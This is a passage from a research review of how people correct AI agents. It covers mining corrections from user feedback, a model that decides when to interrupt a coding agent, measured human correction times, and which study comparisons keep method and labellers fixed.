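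Several systems have taken corrections from sources other than dedicated labellers. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) looks for corrections in the responses to an agent's actions, such as the user's next message or an error report. A second model checks each response for a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" counts only as evaluative feedback, while an error report that points to a particular line also gives a hint about what to change. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses a language model to find complaints in real customers' conversations, such as that a product doesn't meet a stated requirement.

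Using customers' messages as corrections takes no extra labelling time, but customers write to get what they want, not to train an agent. Some change the subject or leave without saying what was wrong. The model that sorts the messages can also misclassify them, so the quality of the corrections depends on both the model and the customers.

Other systems use no human corrections in training. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a stronger model scores each step and writes guidance, and a smaller model learns to do the same. *UI-Mate* (2026) uses human demonstrations, which need cleaning, partly because the cursor's position in a screenshot taken just before a click can show where to click.

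A correction can also apply to later tasks, as when a user tells a coding agent to delete temporary files before finishing. *TellOnce* (2026) stores such corrections as rules and leaves the underlying model unchanged. *LiveAsset* (2026) compares the agent's work before and after a correction to infer what the user wanted. Simulated users gave the corrections in both papers' tests, so the results don't show how clearly or consistently real people would state such rules.

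In a September 2026 study, Zhao, Li and colleagues examined when to interrupt a coding agent. Before each action takes effect, a small model either allows it, sends it back with advice, or pauses for human input. This model learned from 5,680 labelled decisions. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote most of the labels, following human-written guidelines. It had information about what happened after each action, which a person supervising the agent live would not have.

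People then checked 2,252 cases in which an interruption seemed justified and rejected 570 of them (25.3%), often because the agent had already noticed its mistake or could easily recover. The check focused on unnecessary interruptions, so it gives little information about how many necessary ones the model missed. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how often people agree with each other. Some other examples of pausing came from real conversations with developers, but in those the agent had chosen to ask a question, so they don't show when a developer would have stepped in unprompted.

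With the best version of the small model, one coding agent solved 22 of 50 tasks instead of 15. Of the model's 242 interruptions, 109 helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm. Two other versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the necessary interruptions, and the agent solved 17 and 18 tasks with them. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, but a flawed action goes ahead if it isn't interrupted.

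In a second test, the researchers hid important details of 100 tasks and let the agent ask for them. The agent's score rose from 23 to 33, but another model with access to the full description played the user. It always replied and gave only the information requested. The coding agent did not train on the interruptions. The study therefore shows that well-timed interruptions can help, but it does not measure human effort or learning from human corrections.

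Two studies measured human effort more directly, but in both, the corrections helped finish a task rather than train the agent. In *Plover*, a written hint took less than 15 seconds, a change to the agent's plan less than 20, and a mark on the screen less than 30. People made these corrections on tasks that an agent was already known to have failed, so the figures exclude the time needed to notice the failure.

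In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, 20 people each supervised the same agent on ten set tasks and ten of their own. On the set tasks, they took an average of 1.6 steps per task, which used 24 of the 117 seconds. On their own tasks, they took an average of 0.9 steps, which used 14 of the 86 seconds. The paper reports a total of 1,476 human steps over the 400 tasks, about three times what these averages imply, so the step counts are uncertain. No 2026 study appears to report how long people spent correcting a computer-using agent during its training, or how often they agreed.

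### Which comparisons hold the method and people fixed

Ideally, a study measuring the effect of changing the task would keep the training method and the labellers the same. The table shows how close these comparisons come to that ideal.

| Comparison | What changed | Same method? | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP with three control devices in MetaDrive | Device | Yes | Same group of five |
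| PVP in a grid world and three driving simulators | Task, device, speed and some of the algorithm | Mostly | Same group of five |
| Three tasks with a simulated robot arm | Task | Yes | Same eight |
| Set web tasks and people's own | Task | Same agent, no training | Same twenty |
| PVP in simulators and on real robots | Task, machine and some of the algorithm | Partly | Not reported |
| PVP with takeovers and with marked corrections | Task and kind of feedback | Partly | No, a script replaced them |

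The robot-arm comparison comes from *Q-OIL*, which found that people take over when progress stalls. This finding draws on three tasks, so it is more likely to hold in other robot-arm tasks, but all three used the same robot, mouse and simulator.

A difference that looks like the effect of a new task may come from the input device. In MetaDrive, the share of steps under human control was 19% with a gamepad and 37% with a keyboard, although the road, the method and the group of people were the same. HACO's success rate ranged from zero with the gamepad to 36% with the steering wheel. Peng, Mo and colleagues suggest that people push a gamepad's stick as far as it will go, and HACO learns badly from such extreme actions.

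Comparisons between games and software agents are even less exact, because they draw on separate studies. Labelling a frame of Space Invaders took 0.36 seconds, while writing a hint in *Plover* took up to 15 seconds. The difference doesn't measure how much harder software agents are to correct, because the person labelling Space Invaders only had to approve or block a move, while the person writing hints had to explain what to do.
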